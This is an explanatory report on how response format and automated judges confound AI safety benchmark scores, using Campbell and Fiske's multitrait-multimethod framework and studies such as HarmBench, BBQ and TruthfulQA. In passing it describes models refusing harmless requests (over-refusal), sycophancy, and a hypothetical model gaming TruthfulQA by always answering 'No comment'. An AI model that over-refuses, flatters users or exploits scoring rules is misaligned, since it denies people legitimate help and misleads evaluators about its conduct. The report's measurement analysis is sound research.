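# Method variance from response format and automated judges in AI safety metrics

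## How a safety score mixes the harm measured with the method used

Method variance is the part of the variation in test scores that comes from the method of measurement rather than from what testers meant to measure. Psychologists have worried about it for about a century, mostly in questionnaires and ratings of people. It now matters for artificial intelligence too, because developers publish safety scores for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and those scores influence which models companies adopt and how regulators assess them. A safety score summarises how often a model does something unwanted, such as falling back on a social stereotype or helping with a crime.

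A safety score reflects both a trait and a method. The trait is the property the score claims to measure, such as social bias, compliance with harmful requests, or sycophancy (the habit of telling users what they want to hear). The method is how evaluators obtain the score, mainly the response format (the form in which the model must answer) and the scorer (whatever turns the answer into a number). Two models can receive different scores because they differ in the trait or because one performs better under the method, and the score alone doesn't show which.

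### One harm, four ways to score it

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model will help someone write a keylogger, a program that secretly records what a person types.

The cheapest test to run is multiple choice. The evaluator prints the request with three or four possible replies beneath it, asks for the letter of the most appropriate one, and compares that letter with an answer key. This scoring method, called exact match, requires no judgement. But the test shows only that the model can pick a refusal out of a list, since the model has no chance to write the program.

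In a free-text test, the model gets the bare request, and the simplest way to score its answer is a keyword rule. A script searches for stock phrases of refusal, such as "I cannot help", and counts every answer without one as compliance. This rule can misclassify an answer that opens with an apology and then supplies the requested code, or one that lacks an apology because the model went off topic. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, found that the length at which evaluators cut off the answer could change a keyword-based rate of harmful answers by up to 30 percent. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports that a keyword detector labelled under 1 percent of answers unsafe and missed most of the unsafe cases that a language model found in the same text.

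Evaluators therefore often use another model to judge the answers. A safety classifier is a model trained specifically to label text as harmful or harmless. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that is given a request and an answer and prompted to decide whether the answer complies. Mazeika and colleagues checked several scorers against human labels on one set of answers. A keyword rule agreed with the human labels 69.9 percent of the time, the safety classifier Llama Guard 66.9 percent, a GPT-4 judge 88.4 percent, and the team's own classifier 93.2 percent. The comparison somewhat favours the team's classifier, since the team wrote the criteria for harm, used them to label the answers, and put the same criteria into the classifier's prompts.

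The criteria for harm also differ between studies, and this may matter more than the percentages. Under the HarmBench rules, a keylogger that does not work still counts as harmful because it is a clear attempt. The judge in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* had to decide whether an answer contained operationally useful harmful content, and broken code might well not meet that criterion.

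A benchmark is a set of test items together with a scoring rule, and three well-known ones combine these choices differently.

*BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) contains 58,492 questions covering nine categories of social bias, such as age, religion and disability. Each question has three answer options, two naming people and one meaning "unknown". In half of the questions, the context gives too little information to choose a person, so "unknown" is correct. In the other half, the context shows which person is the correct answer, and the question tests whether a model follows a stereotype instead.

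HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only, which evaluators try to elicit from a model with direct requests or adversarial prompts. A classifier built on the open model Llama 2 labels each free-text answer. For copyright requests, a program instead checks whether the answer contains the protected text.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions in 38 categories that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception. In the main version, the model being tested writes a sentence, and either humans or GPT-judge, a model trained for this purpose, decide whether it is true. The multiple-choice version instead bases the score on how much probability the model gives to true and false reference answers.

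A developer who reports "a TruthfulQA score" has therefore left out an important detail, which is the version of the test used. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) used a third version, with multiple-choice questions scored by exact match.

### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

The standard way of separating trait from method comes from the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske. Their 1959 paper, *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treated every test as a "trait-method unit", a particular content combined with a procedure that could also be used for other content. Both the content and the procedure affect people's scores.

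It is hard to tell how much of a score reflects the harm measured and how much reflects the method used. In 1920 the psychologist E. L. Thorndike noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of their voices had a correlation of 0.63. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Thorndike thought 0.63 was unreasonably high and attributed it to halo, the spread of a rater's general impression into separate ratings. He was probably right, but a sceptic could have replied that clever teachers speak better, and collecting more ratings by the same method would not have settled the argument.

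Campbell and Fiske asked for two kinds of evidence. Convergent validity is agreement between independent methods intended to measure the same trait. Discriminant validity means that a test does not agree too closely with tests of other traits. Psychologists at the time were less used to rejecting a test for too much agreement than for too little, but a "social intelligence" test was a classic case. Its subtests correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but they correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with subtests of general mental alertness that used the same kind of task (memory, comprehension or vocabulary). There was therefore little evidence that the test measured a separate social ability.

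To get both sorts of evidence, a researcher measures at least two traits with each of at least two methods and tabulates the correlations between all the measures. Psychologists calculate these correlations across people, but in AI evaluation they are calculated across models, so each one shows whether models that do well on one test also tend to do well on another. The resulting table, called a multitrait-multimethod matrix, has four kinds of entry.

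| Entry | Campbell and Fiske's name | An example from AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, same method | Reliability diagonal | Two sets of harmful requests, both in free text with one LLM judge |
| Same trait, different method | Validity diagonal | Harmful requests in multiple choice and in free text |
| Different trait, same method | Heterotrait-monomethod triangle | Harmful requests and social bias, both in multiple choice |
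| Different trait, different method | Heterotrait-heteromethod triangle | Harmful requests in free text, social bias in multiple choice |

Campbell and Fiske read the matrix by four criteria, one for convergent validity and three for discriminant validity:

1. Correlations between different methods for one trait should be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing.
2. Each of them should exceed the correlations, in its own row and column, between measures that share neither trait nor method.
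3. A measure should correlate more highly with another method's measure of its own trait than with measures of other traits that use its own method.
4. The traits should show the same pattern of relations to one another whichever methods the researcher uses.

Campbell and Fiske required that two measures of the same trait correlate more strongly than measures that share neither trait nor method. They stated this seemingly obvious requirement because published tests often failed it. Their requirement that a shared trait outweigh a shared method bears most directly on AI benchmarks. In their made-up matrix, trait A correlates with itself at 0.57 across methods 1 and 2. Traits A and B correlate at 0.51 under method 1, which narrowly passes, but at 0.68 under method 2, which fails. Campbell and Fiske thought this kind of failure was typical of research on individual differences.

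The matrix also measures method variance. Traits A and B correlate at 0.51 when both use method 1, but at 0.22 when A uses method 1 and B uses method 2. Both correlations are between the same two traits, so if the tests are about equally reliable, the drop comes from removing the shared method.

Real data could look much worse. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated their classmates' courtesy and honesty, and the two ratings correlated at 0.74. The researchers also measured courtesy with a word-association test, which correlated with the courtesy ratings at only 0.13. The safer conclusion is that children tend to give high ratings on everything to classmates they like. Without the word-association test, someone would have concluded from the ratings that polite children are honest.

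Whether part of a score counts as trait or method depends on what the score is meant to measure. As Campbell and Fiske put it, "an unwanted response set for one tester may be a trait for another". For example, a model's readiness to refuse anything that sounds dangerous is a nuisance to a researcher comparing how well models recognise real harm, but it is what a researcher studying over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, wants to measure.

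Psychologists still use the criteria. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, restate them and list their weaknesses: raw correlations mix real relations with measurement error, and the 1959 version had no significance tests. More complex factor models, which estimate a separate factor for each method, often fail to converge on a solution.

### What the additive model implies

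The reasoning behind the criteria becomes exact if each score is a sum:

score = λ × trait part + μ × method part + error

The trait part is how much of the trait a given model has. The method part is how well or badly that model does under the method, whatever the trait. The loadings λ and μ set how strongly each part counts. To keep the arithmetic simple, we scale the scores and both parts to mean 0 and variance 1, give every test the same loadings, and assume that traits, methods and errors are unrelated to one another. Two different traits may still have a correlation of ρ, but two different methods are unrelated.

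On that scale, the correlation between two scores is the average of their product across models. When the two sums are multiplied out, every term that pairs a trait with a method, or anything with an error, averages to zero. The correlation is therefore λ² times the correlation between the trait parts plus μ² times the correlation between the method parts. All four kinds of entry follow from this formula, because the correlation between trait parts is 1 for the same trait and ρ for different traits, and the correlation between method parts is 1 for the same method and 0 for different methods.

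Take two invented cases in which social bias and compliance with harmful requests correlate at 0.2.

| Entry | Formula | Case 1: λ = 0.6, μ = 0.6 | Case 2: λ = 0.8, μ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same trait, same method | λ² + μ² | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Same trait, different method | λ² | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Different trait, same method | ρλ² + μ² | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Different trait, different method | ρλ² | 0.07 | 0.13 |

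In case 1, a multiple-choice bias score is more similar to a multiple-choice score for harmful requests (0.43) than to a free-text bias score (0.36), so grouping the tests by similarity would produce a multiple-choice group and a free-text group. In case 2, the corresponding figures are 0.22 and 0.64, and the tests would instead group by the harm they are meant to measure, bias or harmful requests.

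The reliabilities in the top row, 0.72 and 0.73, are nearly identical, so a developer who reran each test on fresh items would find the scores about equally stable in both cases. Repeating a measurement with the same method cannot reveal method variance, because both the method and the trait stay the same.

Scores group by trait when λ²(1 − ρ) is larger than μ². With ρ at 0.2, the method loading has to reach about nine tenths of the trait loading before scores group by method instead. With ρ at 0.8, less than half is enough. So when two closely related harms cluster by method, the method part may still be modest. A better gauge of its size, which Campbell and Fiske used, is the different-trait, same-method correlation minus the different-trait, different-method correlation. In the model, this difference equals μ², which is 0.36 in case 1 and 0.09 in case 2.

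The assumption most likely to fail in AI evaluation is that different methods are unrelated. If the method parts in case 1 correlate at 0.5, the same-trait, different-method correlation rises from 0.36 to 0.54, and the test looks much better validated although it captures no more of the trait. The different-trait, different-method correlation rises by the same amount, from 0.07 to 0.25. Campbell and Fiske expected this problem and advised researchers to judge the difference between the two correlations, which stays at 0.29, rather than the size of either.

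Two automated scorers can easily overlap in this way. Mazeika and colleagues trained a spare classifier on a different base model so that people developing attacks would not tune their attacks against the official one. The official classifier made 41 errors against human labels and the spare made 51, with 26 in common. The team considered the two classifiers distinct enough to prevent overfitting. They do less well as independent methods in Campbell and Fiske's sense, because unrelated errors at those rates would have coincided fewer than five times.

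Researchers have also used an additive split on real models. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) gave 56 language models a 300-item personality questionnaire for which answers from 20,993 people already existed. Agreeing with some items indicates more of a trait, and agreeing with others indicates less. If the trait accounts for most of the variation, respondents with high raw scores on one set of items should have low raw scores on the other. If a general tendency to agree accounts for most of it, raw scores on the two sets should rise together. The study concludes that the differences between models reflect response bias rather than the traits. Although personality is not a safety trait, safety evaluators also use rating scales.

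### Level shifts and rank changes

Correlations measure whether models keep their relative positions, not how high the scores are. The calculation uses each score's distance from the average, so if a new method adds ten points to every model's score, the average also rises by ten and the correlation does not change. This is called a level shift. A rank change, which alters the order of the models, does affect the correlation.

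For five invented models, here is the percentage of answers to harmful requests that each of three scorers labels harmful. A buyer accepts any model that scores below 15 percent.

| Model | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 | Scorer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 14% | 12% |
| B | 8% | 18% | 20% |
| C | 12% | 22% | 4% |
| D | 16% | 26% | 16% |
| E | 20% | 30% | 8% |
| Average | 12% | 22% | 12% |
| Correlation with scorer 1 | – | 1.0 | −0.3 |
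| Models that pass | A, B, C | A | A, C, E |

Scorer 2's rates correlate perfectly with scorer 1's, but two models that pass under scorer 1 fail under scorer 2. A buyer who knows this can fix it by raising the pass mark to 25 percent, which lets the same three models through. Scorer 3 has the same average as scorer 1 and passes the same number of models, so comparing averages would not reveal a problem. But it passes E, which scorer 1 rates the worst of the five, and fails B. Changing the pass mark doesn't help, because B has the highest rate under scorer 3 and any mark that passes B passes every model.

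A buyer using a pass mark needs to know about both level shifts and rank changes, which require different evidence. A correlation matrix can reveal rank changes but misses every level shift. Marsh and colleagues' additional guideline on the consistency of means across methods does not detect level shifts either, because those means are averages of correlations, not scores. Comparing average scores does find level shifts, but it can miss even a complete reshuffling of the ranks.

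Real cases are seldom pure, because percentages have a floor and a ceiling, and a large shift toward either one pushes models' scores closer together. A keyword detector that labels under 1 percent of answers unsafe leaves models less than one percentage point in which to differ, on average. Campbell and Fiske warned that a restricted range of scores lowers correlations, so a low correlation between this detector and another scorer would partly reflect the narrow range.

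Desai and colleagues found that scores mixed what was measured with the method used when they compared their results with those published by HELM, a large evaluation suite, for three models that both had tested. They expected score levels to differ because they had prompted the models differently, so they did not count that against a benchmark, but they discarded four benchmarks that ranked the three models in a different order. One of these was a reasoning test called bAbI. Its instructions require a one-word answer, but on 52 of its 1,000 items the answer key has two words, such as "west north". Of the 53 models in the study, 47 scored zero on all 52 items. For those 47, the flaw only lowered the level of the scores, by at most about five points. A model could score on those items only by disobeying the instructions, and doing so moved it up the ranking.

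The average score on a safety test can also stay stable while the models' ranks change. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on a sycophancy benchmark, both directly and inside programs that manage calls to a model. One such program splits a question into pieces, sends them to separate copies of the model and merges the replies. It usually drops the answer options when it splits the question, so the copies treat a multiple-choice question as an open one. Under this arrangement, the score of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 16.8 points and that of Llama 4 rose by 18.8. The two models thus moved 35.6 points relative to each other, almost the full range of the six models' direct scores, which ran from 11 to 49 percent. Yet the average over all models and arrangements was 34.5 percent, against 33.8 percent for direct questions.

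Gringras estimated the reliability of a composite score over the study's four safety benchmarks at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. Gringras concludes that, with this much uncertainty, a single composite number is a poor basis for deciding whether to deploy a model.

### Format and scorer usually change together

This report has so far treated "method" as a single thing an evaluator can switch, but in practice it nearly always combines a response format with a scorer. Multiple-choice answers can be checked against an answer key without a judge, but free-text answers can't, so an evaluator who moves from multiple choice to free text also changes the scorer. For example, *SafeLawBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal safety questions, uses a pattern-matching script to extract the chosen option in its multiple-choice part. For its open questions, it uses GPT-4o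 to compare answers with a reference, and GPT-4o agrees with human labels 82.2 percent of the time.

Gringras gave models the same items in multiple-choice and free-text form. Free-text scores were higher by 4.8 points on BBQ and 19.6 points on sycophancy, but lower by 9.2 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A script extracted the multiple-choice answers and an LLM judge scored the free text, so, as Gringras states, the gaps measure the whole protocol and not format alone. The 19.6-point gap could come entirely from format, but it could also combine 5 points from format with 14.6 from a generous judge, or 30 points from format with a strict judge taking back 10.4. We can't tell which from the total. The judge in SafeLawBench disagrees with humans on 17.8 percent of answers, and a judge with that rate of disagreement could by itself produce a gap as large as the one on BBQ if its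 errors ran mostly in one direction.

Format and scorer can also interact, in which case the total can't be divided between them. Lin and colleagues count "No comment" as a truthful answer because it asserts nothing false, so a model that gave that answer to all 817 questions would get a perfect score for truthfulness. They score informativeness separately for this reason. A model can take full advantage of this scoring rule only in a format that lets it write its own answer.

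A researcher can isolate the effect of the scorer by scoring the same answers in several ways. They can isolate the effect of format by keeping the scorer fixed, for instance by having the same human raters read a model's written answers and its choices from a list. Without one of these steps, they can attribute a gap between multiple-choice and free-text results only to the two procedures as wholes, not to format alone.

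When two procedures differ in both response format and scorer but give the same result, their agreement is stronger evidence than if only the format or only the scorer had differed, because the result held under both changes. Lin and colleagues found that larger models from 2021 were less truthful than smaller ones when human raters scored their free-text answers. In one family, the largest model was 17 percent less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. The multiple-choice version, which used no human raters, showed the same tendency, so they reasoned that the raters could not have caused it.

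Desai and colleagues point out that collections of benchmarks built by different teams are not fully crossed, meaning that not every trait is measured by every method. In their collection, LLM judges or classifiers score nearly all the refusal benchmarks, while most of the bias benchmarks rely on matched answers or on formulas applied to them. Two refusal benchmarks therefore share a trait and a method, while a refusal benchmark and a bias benchmark usually share neither. Campbell and Fiske described the same problem in psychology. A psychologist who predicts that A correlates with B but not with C, and who measures A and B by questionnaire but C by observation, may confirm the prediction only because A and B share a method. In the two invented cases above, such a collection would show correlations of 0.72 within a trait and 0.07 between traits when method dominates, and 0.73 and 0.13 when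 trait dominates. Either pair of numbers would look like excellent evidence that the benchmarks measure separate harms.

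## Fifty-six benchmarks compared by concept and by score format

Desai and colleagues provide the broadest evidence so far on whether safety scores depend on the harm being measured or the method used to measure it, although their collection is not fully crossed. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, more benchmarks than any earlier dataset of this kind. The models belong to 31 families, such as Qwen 2.5 and Llama 2, and the open ones range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

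Benchmark papers are often vague about what a test measures, so the team had to sort the tests itself. It took a short phrase from each paper, used HELM's categories where they existed, and grouped similar phrases under one label. For example, SG-Bench's "safety discrimination capabilities" and Aegis's "content safety dataset" both went under safety detection. This produced four capability labels (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation) and seven safety labels (refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour).

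The team dropped the four benchmarks that disagreed with HELM and another four on which the best model led the median model by less than 5 percent of the score range. That left 48 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 31 for safety. The paper lists the original 56 as 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety, but six of the eight dropped benchmarks, including bAbI, measure capabilities, so the correct split is probably 23 and 33.

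### Agreement within and between labels

For each pair of benchmarks, the team calculated a Spearman correlation, which compares how the two benchmarks rank the models. The results therefore reflect changes in rank but not shifts in scores that leave the ranking unchanged.

Models from the same family share much of their training and tend to score alike, so the 53 models are not independent observations. The team therefore used a cluster bootstrap to estimate uncertainty. It repeatedly drew whole families at random, with replacement, and recalculated the result from the models in those families. The spread of the recalculated results gives the confidence interval.

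Capability benchmarks with the same label agreed much better than safety benchmarks with the same label, with an average correlation 0.29 higher. Among benchmarks labelled refusal, safety detection or bias, correlations were often close to zero or negative, so a model's rank on one test could be useless for predicting its rank on another with the same label. The gap between capability and safety benchmarks was 0.21 among models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among later ones, so it does not come from older, weaker models.

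The capability labels met Campbell and Fiske's first criterion, agreement within a trait, but discriminated poorly between traits. With summarisation left out, benchmarks with different capability labels agreed as closely on average as benchmarks with the same label (a difference of 0.00). A model that ranks high in reasoning also ranks high in knowledge and comprehension. One likely reason is general ability, which raises scores on all these tests. Desai and colleagues did not remove its effect before comparing the benchmarks.

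General ability also affects scores on some safety benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated slightly more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks for other safety concepts, with an average difference of 0.04 in absolute correlation.

Refusal and over-refusal scores, both oriented so that higher is better, correlated at −0.42. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. This supports the decision to measure over-refusal separately.

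### Predicting single answers from one trait or two

Rankings reduce each benchmark to one number per model. To use more of the data, the team also analysed single answers on the 37 benchmarks where each answer counts as right or wrong. It used item response theory, a family of statistical models developed for school and aptitude tests. The simplest version gives each language model m a trait level θ and each test item i a difficulty b:

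P(model m gets item i right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θₘ − bᵢ)))

The probability is 50 percent if the trait level equals the difficulty, 73 percent if the trait level is one unit higher, and 27 percent if it is one unit lower.

For each pair of benchmarks, the team fitted this formula twice, once with a single trait level per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate level for each benchmark. Suppose a model has a level of 1 on benchmark A and −1 on benchmark B, and all items have a difficulty of 0. The two-trait version can predict 73 percent on A and 27 percent on B, while the one-trait version predicts around 50 percent on both. This analysis also ignores level shifts, because if B is harder for every model by the same amount, the item difficulties absorb the difference and one trait is enough.

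A version with more parameters nearly always fits the data better, so the team hid a fifth of the answers and compared how well each version predicted them. It measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The gain is the two-trait AUC minus the one-trait AUC, so a gain near zero means one shared trait predicts about as well as two.

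| Benchmarks in the pair | Mean gain from a second trait | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 | 0.0019 to 0.0024 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 | 0.015 to 0.018 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 0.011 | 0.010 to 0.011 |
| Any capability label, same for both | 0.012 | 0.011 to 0.012 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 | 0.021 to 0.022 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 | 0.006 to 0.013 |
| Any safety label, same for both | 0.032 | 0.032 to 0.033 |
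| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 | 0.060 to 0.064 |

These gains are small, but one trait already predicts many answers well, which leaves little room for improvement. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* reports a one-trait analysis of 81 models on XSTest, which mixes harmless prompts that sound dangerous with unsafe ones. The AUC on hidden answers was 0.899, so a gain of 0.032 would cover about a third of the remaining distance to perfect prediction.

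The table broadly agrees with the rankings, but refusal benchmarks need a second trait only slightly more than reasoning benchmarks do (0.021 against 0.016). For the safety average to reach 0.032, the pairs labelled bias, ethics, safety detection or unsafe behaviour must average about 0.04 or more. So the weak agreement among safety benchmarks seems to come largely from those labels. The intervals are too narrow for a general claim about safety benchmarks, because the team resampled only the items, not the benchmarks or the models.

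### Race and gender bias

The results so far don't separate harm from method, so Desai and colleagues ran two narrower tests. The first used benchmarks that score race bias, gender bias or both. If these scores reflect the group a model is biased against, the model's gender score on BBQ should resemble its gender score on another benchmark more than it resembles its race score on BBQ.

The team first used hierarchical clustering, which turns a table of correlations into a tree. The distance between two tests is 1 minus their correlation, so tests that correlate at 0.8 are 0.2 apart and tests that correlate at −0.4 are 1.4 apart. The procedure starts with every test on its own, joins the two closest, and keeps joining the closest groups until one remains. The team used complete linkage, which defines the distance between two groups as the largest distance between a test in one and a test in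 the other. A test can therefore join a group early only if it resembles every member.

The resulting tree grouped race and gender scores from the same benchmark together. The average correlation was 0.72 higher between scores from the same benchmark for different groups of people than between scores from different benchmarks for the same group. The difference was 0.66 among older models and 0.78 among newer ones.

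These correlations fall far short of Campbell and Fiske's requirement that measures sharing a trait correlate more strongly than measures sharing a method. In the additive model, the difference between the two correlations equals μ² − λ²(1 − ρ). If the difference is 0.72, μ² must be at least 0.72, so the method accounts for at least 72 percent of the variance in scores and the trait for at most 28 percent.

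However, "method" here covers everything that distinguishes one benchmark from another, including how bias is defined. BBQ tests for stereotyped answers. The fairness test in DecodingTrust, a collection of safety benchmarks, asks a model to predict from a personal profile whether someone earns more than $50,000, then compares the predictions across groups. A model could do well on one and badly on the other even if response format and scorer had no effect. The result does show that separate race and gender scores from the same benchmark add little to each other for ranking models.

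### Score format against concept

The second test deals with format more directly. Desai and colleagues define "score format" as a response format together with its scorer, and distinguish multiple choice, free answers scored by exact match, and free answers scored by an LLM judge. The last category includes safety classifiers, such as the one built for HarmBench. They analysed all the benchmarks labelled reasoning, comprehension or refusal, because each of these labels covers more than one score format.

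The clustering tree again grouped benchmarks more by score format than by concept label. Most of the judged benchmarks formed a separate group, while multiple-choice and exact-match free-answer benchmarks were harder to tell apart. The multiple-choice part of SG-Bench, which is labeled refusal, clustered with other multiple-choice tests instead of the judged refusal tests.

To put numbers on this, the team used a partial Mantel test. It begins with a regression in which each observation is a pair of benchmarks:

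correlation of the two rankings = constant + β(concept) × same concept + β(format) × same format + error

If a match is coded as 1 and a mismatch as 0, β(format) is the extra correlation associated with sharing a format among pairs that are alike in concept. Biologists use the same kind of regression to study animals. *Constructing, conducting and interpreting animal social network analysis* gives the example of testing whether related animals associate more, controlling for whether they are the same sex.

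An ordinary significance test would be misleading because the pairs are not independent. Twenty benchmarks make 190 pairs, and one odd benchmark affects 19 of them. A Mantel test accounts for this by shuffling whole benchmarks. In its simplest form, it keeps the table of correlations fixed, randomly reorders the benchmarks' names along the rows and columns together, and recalculates the coefficient. After many shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffles that produced a coefficient at least as large as the real one.

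| How the team coded format | β(format) | β(concept) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, exact-match free answer, or LLM judge | 0.275 (p < 0.0001) | 0.138 (p = 0.003) |
| LLM judge or anything else | 0.526 (p < 0.0001) | −0.058 (p = 0.998) |

With three formats, sharing a format goes with about twice as much extra agreement as sharing a concept. With two formats, sharing a concept adds no agreement. The p-value of 0.998 makes sense if the test is one-sided and almost every shuffle gave a higher concept coefficient than the real data did. The paper gives p-values for these coefficients but no confidence intervals, so we don't know how precise the estimates are.

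The p-values may also be too small. Quilodrán, Currat and Montoya-Burgos (2023), in *Benchmarking the Mantel test and derived methods for testing association*, simulated unrelated variables on a map where nearby places resemble each other. The tests gave too many false positives when this resemblance affected several variables, but not when it affected only one. Benchmarks have no location, but some also resemble each other closely. For example, XSafety in English and XSafety in three other languages count as two benchmarks but share a concept, a format and most of their content.

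### Which pairs can separate format from concept

A bigger difficulty is that every judged benchmark in this analysis is a refusal benchmark. According to the paper's lists, the three labels cover eight reasoning, two comprehension and ten refusal tests, and an LLM judge or classifier scores nine of the ten refusal tests. With format coded as judged or not, the 190 pairs divide as follows.

| Pair | Number | Same concept? | Same format? |
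|---|---|---|---|
| Two judged refusal tests | 36 | Yes | Yes |
| Two reasoning or two comprehension tests | 29 | Yes | Yes |
| Judged refusal test with a reasoning or comprehension test | 90 | No | No |
| Reasoning test with a comprehension test | 16 | No | Yes |
| SG-Bench multiple choice with a reasoning or comprehension test | 10 | No | Yes |
| SG-Bench multiple choice with a judged refusal test | 9 | Yes | No |

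In the first three rows, which contain 155 of the 190 pairs, every pair either matches on both concept and format or differs on both, so only the other 35 pairs can show which of the two matters. Sixteen of those 35 combine reasoning with comprehension, two labels that were already indistinguishable in the rankings. In the regression, their agreement counts in favour of format because both are unjudged, but general ability explains it just as well.

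The remaining 19 pairs all involve one benchmark, the multiple-choice part of SG-Bench. If the team had used two broad labels, "refusal" and "capability", concept and format would have differed only on these 19 pairs. We therefore can't tell from the large format coefficient whether judged refusal tests agree because of the judge or because they all measure refusal.

The multiple-choice part of SG-Bench ranks models somewhat like two reasoning tests do, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.50. But adding a second trait improved predictions of single answers by 0.035 and 0.030 for the same two pairs, more than for most pairs of a safety and a capability benchmark. SG-Bench therefore also measures something that the reasoning tests don't.

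To check whether the choice of judge mattered, Desai and colleagues rescored four benchmarks with Llama 3.3 70B instead of Qwen3-30B. The difference between the format and concept coefficients stayed at 0.58, so a quirk of one judge is unlikely to have produced the result. The other refusal benchmarks scored by a judge use different scorers, including classifiers based on Llama 2 and Mistral. But replacing one judge with another can't show what would happen without any judge, and agreement across such varied scorers fits equally well with the simpler explanation that the benchmarks measure the same harm.

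The regression excludes the over-refusal benchmarks, which could have helped because the same judges score them and they carry a different label. Their rankings correlate at −0.42 with those of the refusal benchmarks, which suggests that being scored by a judge is not enough to make rankings agree. A method effect is still possible, because a strong tendency to refuse would raise one score and lower the other, and this could hide a smaller effect of the judge.

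The contrast between format and concept was 0.43 among older models and 0.84 among newer ones. This might mean that the scoring method has become more important, or that refusing harmful requests and solving reasoning problems have become more separate abilities. Distinguishing these explanations would require reasoning questions with judged free-text answers and several more refusal tests in multiple-choice form.

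### BBQ accuracy as a measure of reasoning

Desai and colleagues also looked for individual benchmarks with the wrong label. They took a benchmark's average correlation with tests of a suspected concept, ignoring signs, and subtracted its average correlation with other tests under its own label. A positive result means the benchmark ranks models more like tests of the suspected concept than like the other tests under its label.

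BBQ accuracy, which is labeled as a bias measure, was closer to reasoning than to bias by 0.15 (95 percent interval 0.07 to 0.23). DecodingTrust's fairness test was closer to knowledge than to bias by 0.14 (0.05 to 0.24). As a check, the team tried the same procedure on OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark. It was far closer to its own label than to any of three capability labels, with differences from −0.62 to −0.52, so the procedure doesn't relabel every safety test as a capability test.

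The idea about BBQ came from Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), who looked for a few underlying abilities behind the HELM scores of 29 models in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. BBQ was tied to their reasoning factor as strongly as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But 29 models is a small sample, and the fit was poor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a later analysis of the same results that found two factors, one of which heavily influenced every benchmark. BBQ's link to the reasoning factor may therefore reflect general ability.

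Reasoning could affect BBQ scores. One BBQ item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. A model might choose John because of a stereotype, or it might choose either person because it misread the question, and all these errors lower accuracy equally.

BBQ's bias score was designed to separate them. *MASCRDM* (2026) gives the formula for questions with too little context:

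bias score = 100 × (1 − accuracy) × (2r − 1)

Here r is the share of stereotypical choices among the answers that name a person. Suppose two models each answer "unknown" on 60 of 100 such questions, so both have an accuracy of 60 percent. If the first makes 30 stereotypical choices in its other 40 answers, r is 0.75 and its bias score is 20. If the second makes 20, r is 0.5 and its bias score is 0.

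The accuracy score that Desai and colleagues used also averages two halves that may behave very differently. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared safety benchmarks with a general capability score across 26 chat models. Capability correlated with accuracy at 0.77 on BBQ questions with enough context and at −0.37 on those with too little. More capable models tended to be better at finding an answer in the text but somewhat worse at reporting that the text contained none.

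If that pattern still holds, the link with reasoning comes from the half with enough context, and the gym question is a poor illustration of it. However, Desai and colleagues found that this half was already saturated for race and gender, so more of the variation between good models comes from the other half. Reporting the two accuracies separately, as *MASCRDM* does, would make it possible to check which half accounts for the link.

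Shared method is another possible explanation. BBQ accuracy comes from multiple-choice questions scored by exact match, like several of the reasoning tests, while many of the other bias benchmarks use formulas that compare groups. The relabelling procedure doesn't correct for this difference. However, multiple-choice tests and exact-match free-answer tests ranked models similarly, which weakens the explanation. Comparing BBQ accuracy only with free-answer reasoning tests would be a more direct check.

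Either way, BBQ accuracy alone is weak evidence about bias. A developer could raise it by improving a model's reading comprehension, without changing how often the model's errors follow a stereotype. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ was the only bias benchmark reported at the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 and of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026.

### Other reasons for weak agreement

Two benchmarks under one label may disagree because they define the harm differently. In the bias group, DiscrimEval measures how far a model's decisions differ between groups of people. Another benchmark measures "difference awareness", the ability to treat groups differently where the context calls for it. A model that treated everyone alike would do perfectly on the first and badly on the second. The privacy group includes both ConfAIde, which compares a model's ratings of how sensitive information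 is with people's ratings, and a test of whether a model reveals email addresses. There is no strong reason to expect a model to rank the same on both.

Desai and colleagues accept this point and don't treat low correlations as proof that a benchmark is badly made. They compare such concepts with the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five signs of health that need not correlate. A collection of safety tests could be useful in the same way, but a buyer would need all the scores, since no single "bias" or "privacy" benchmark could replace the others.

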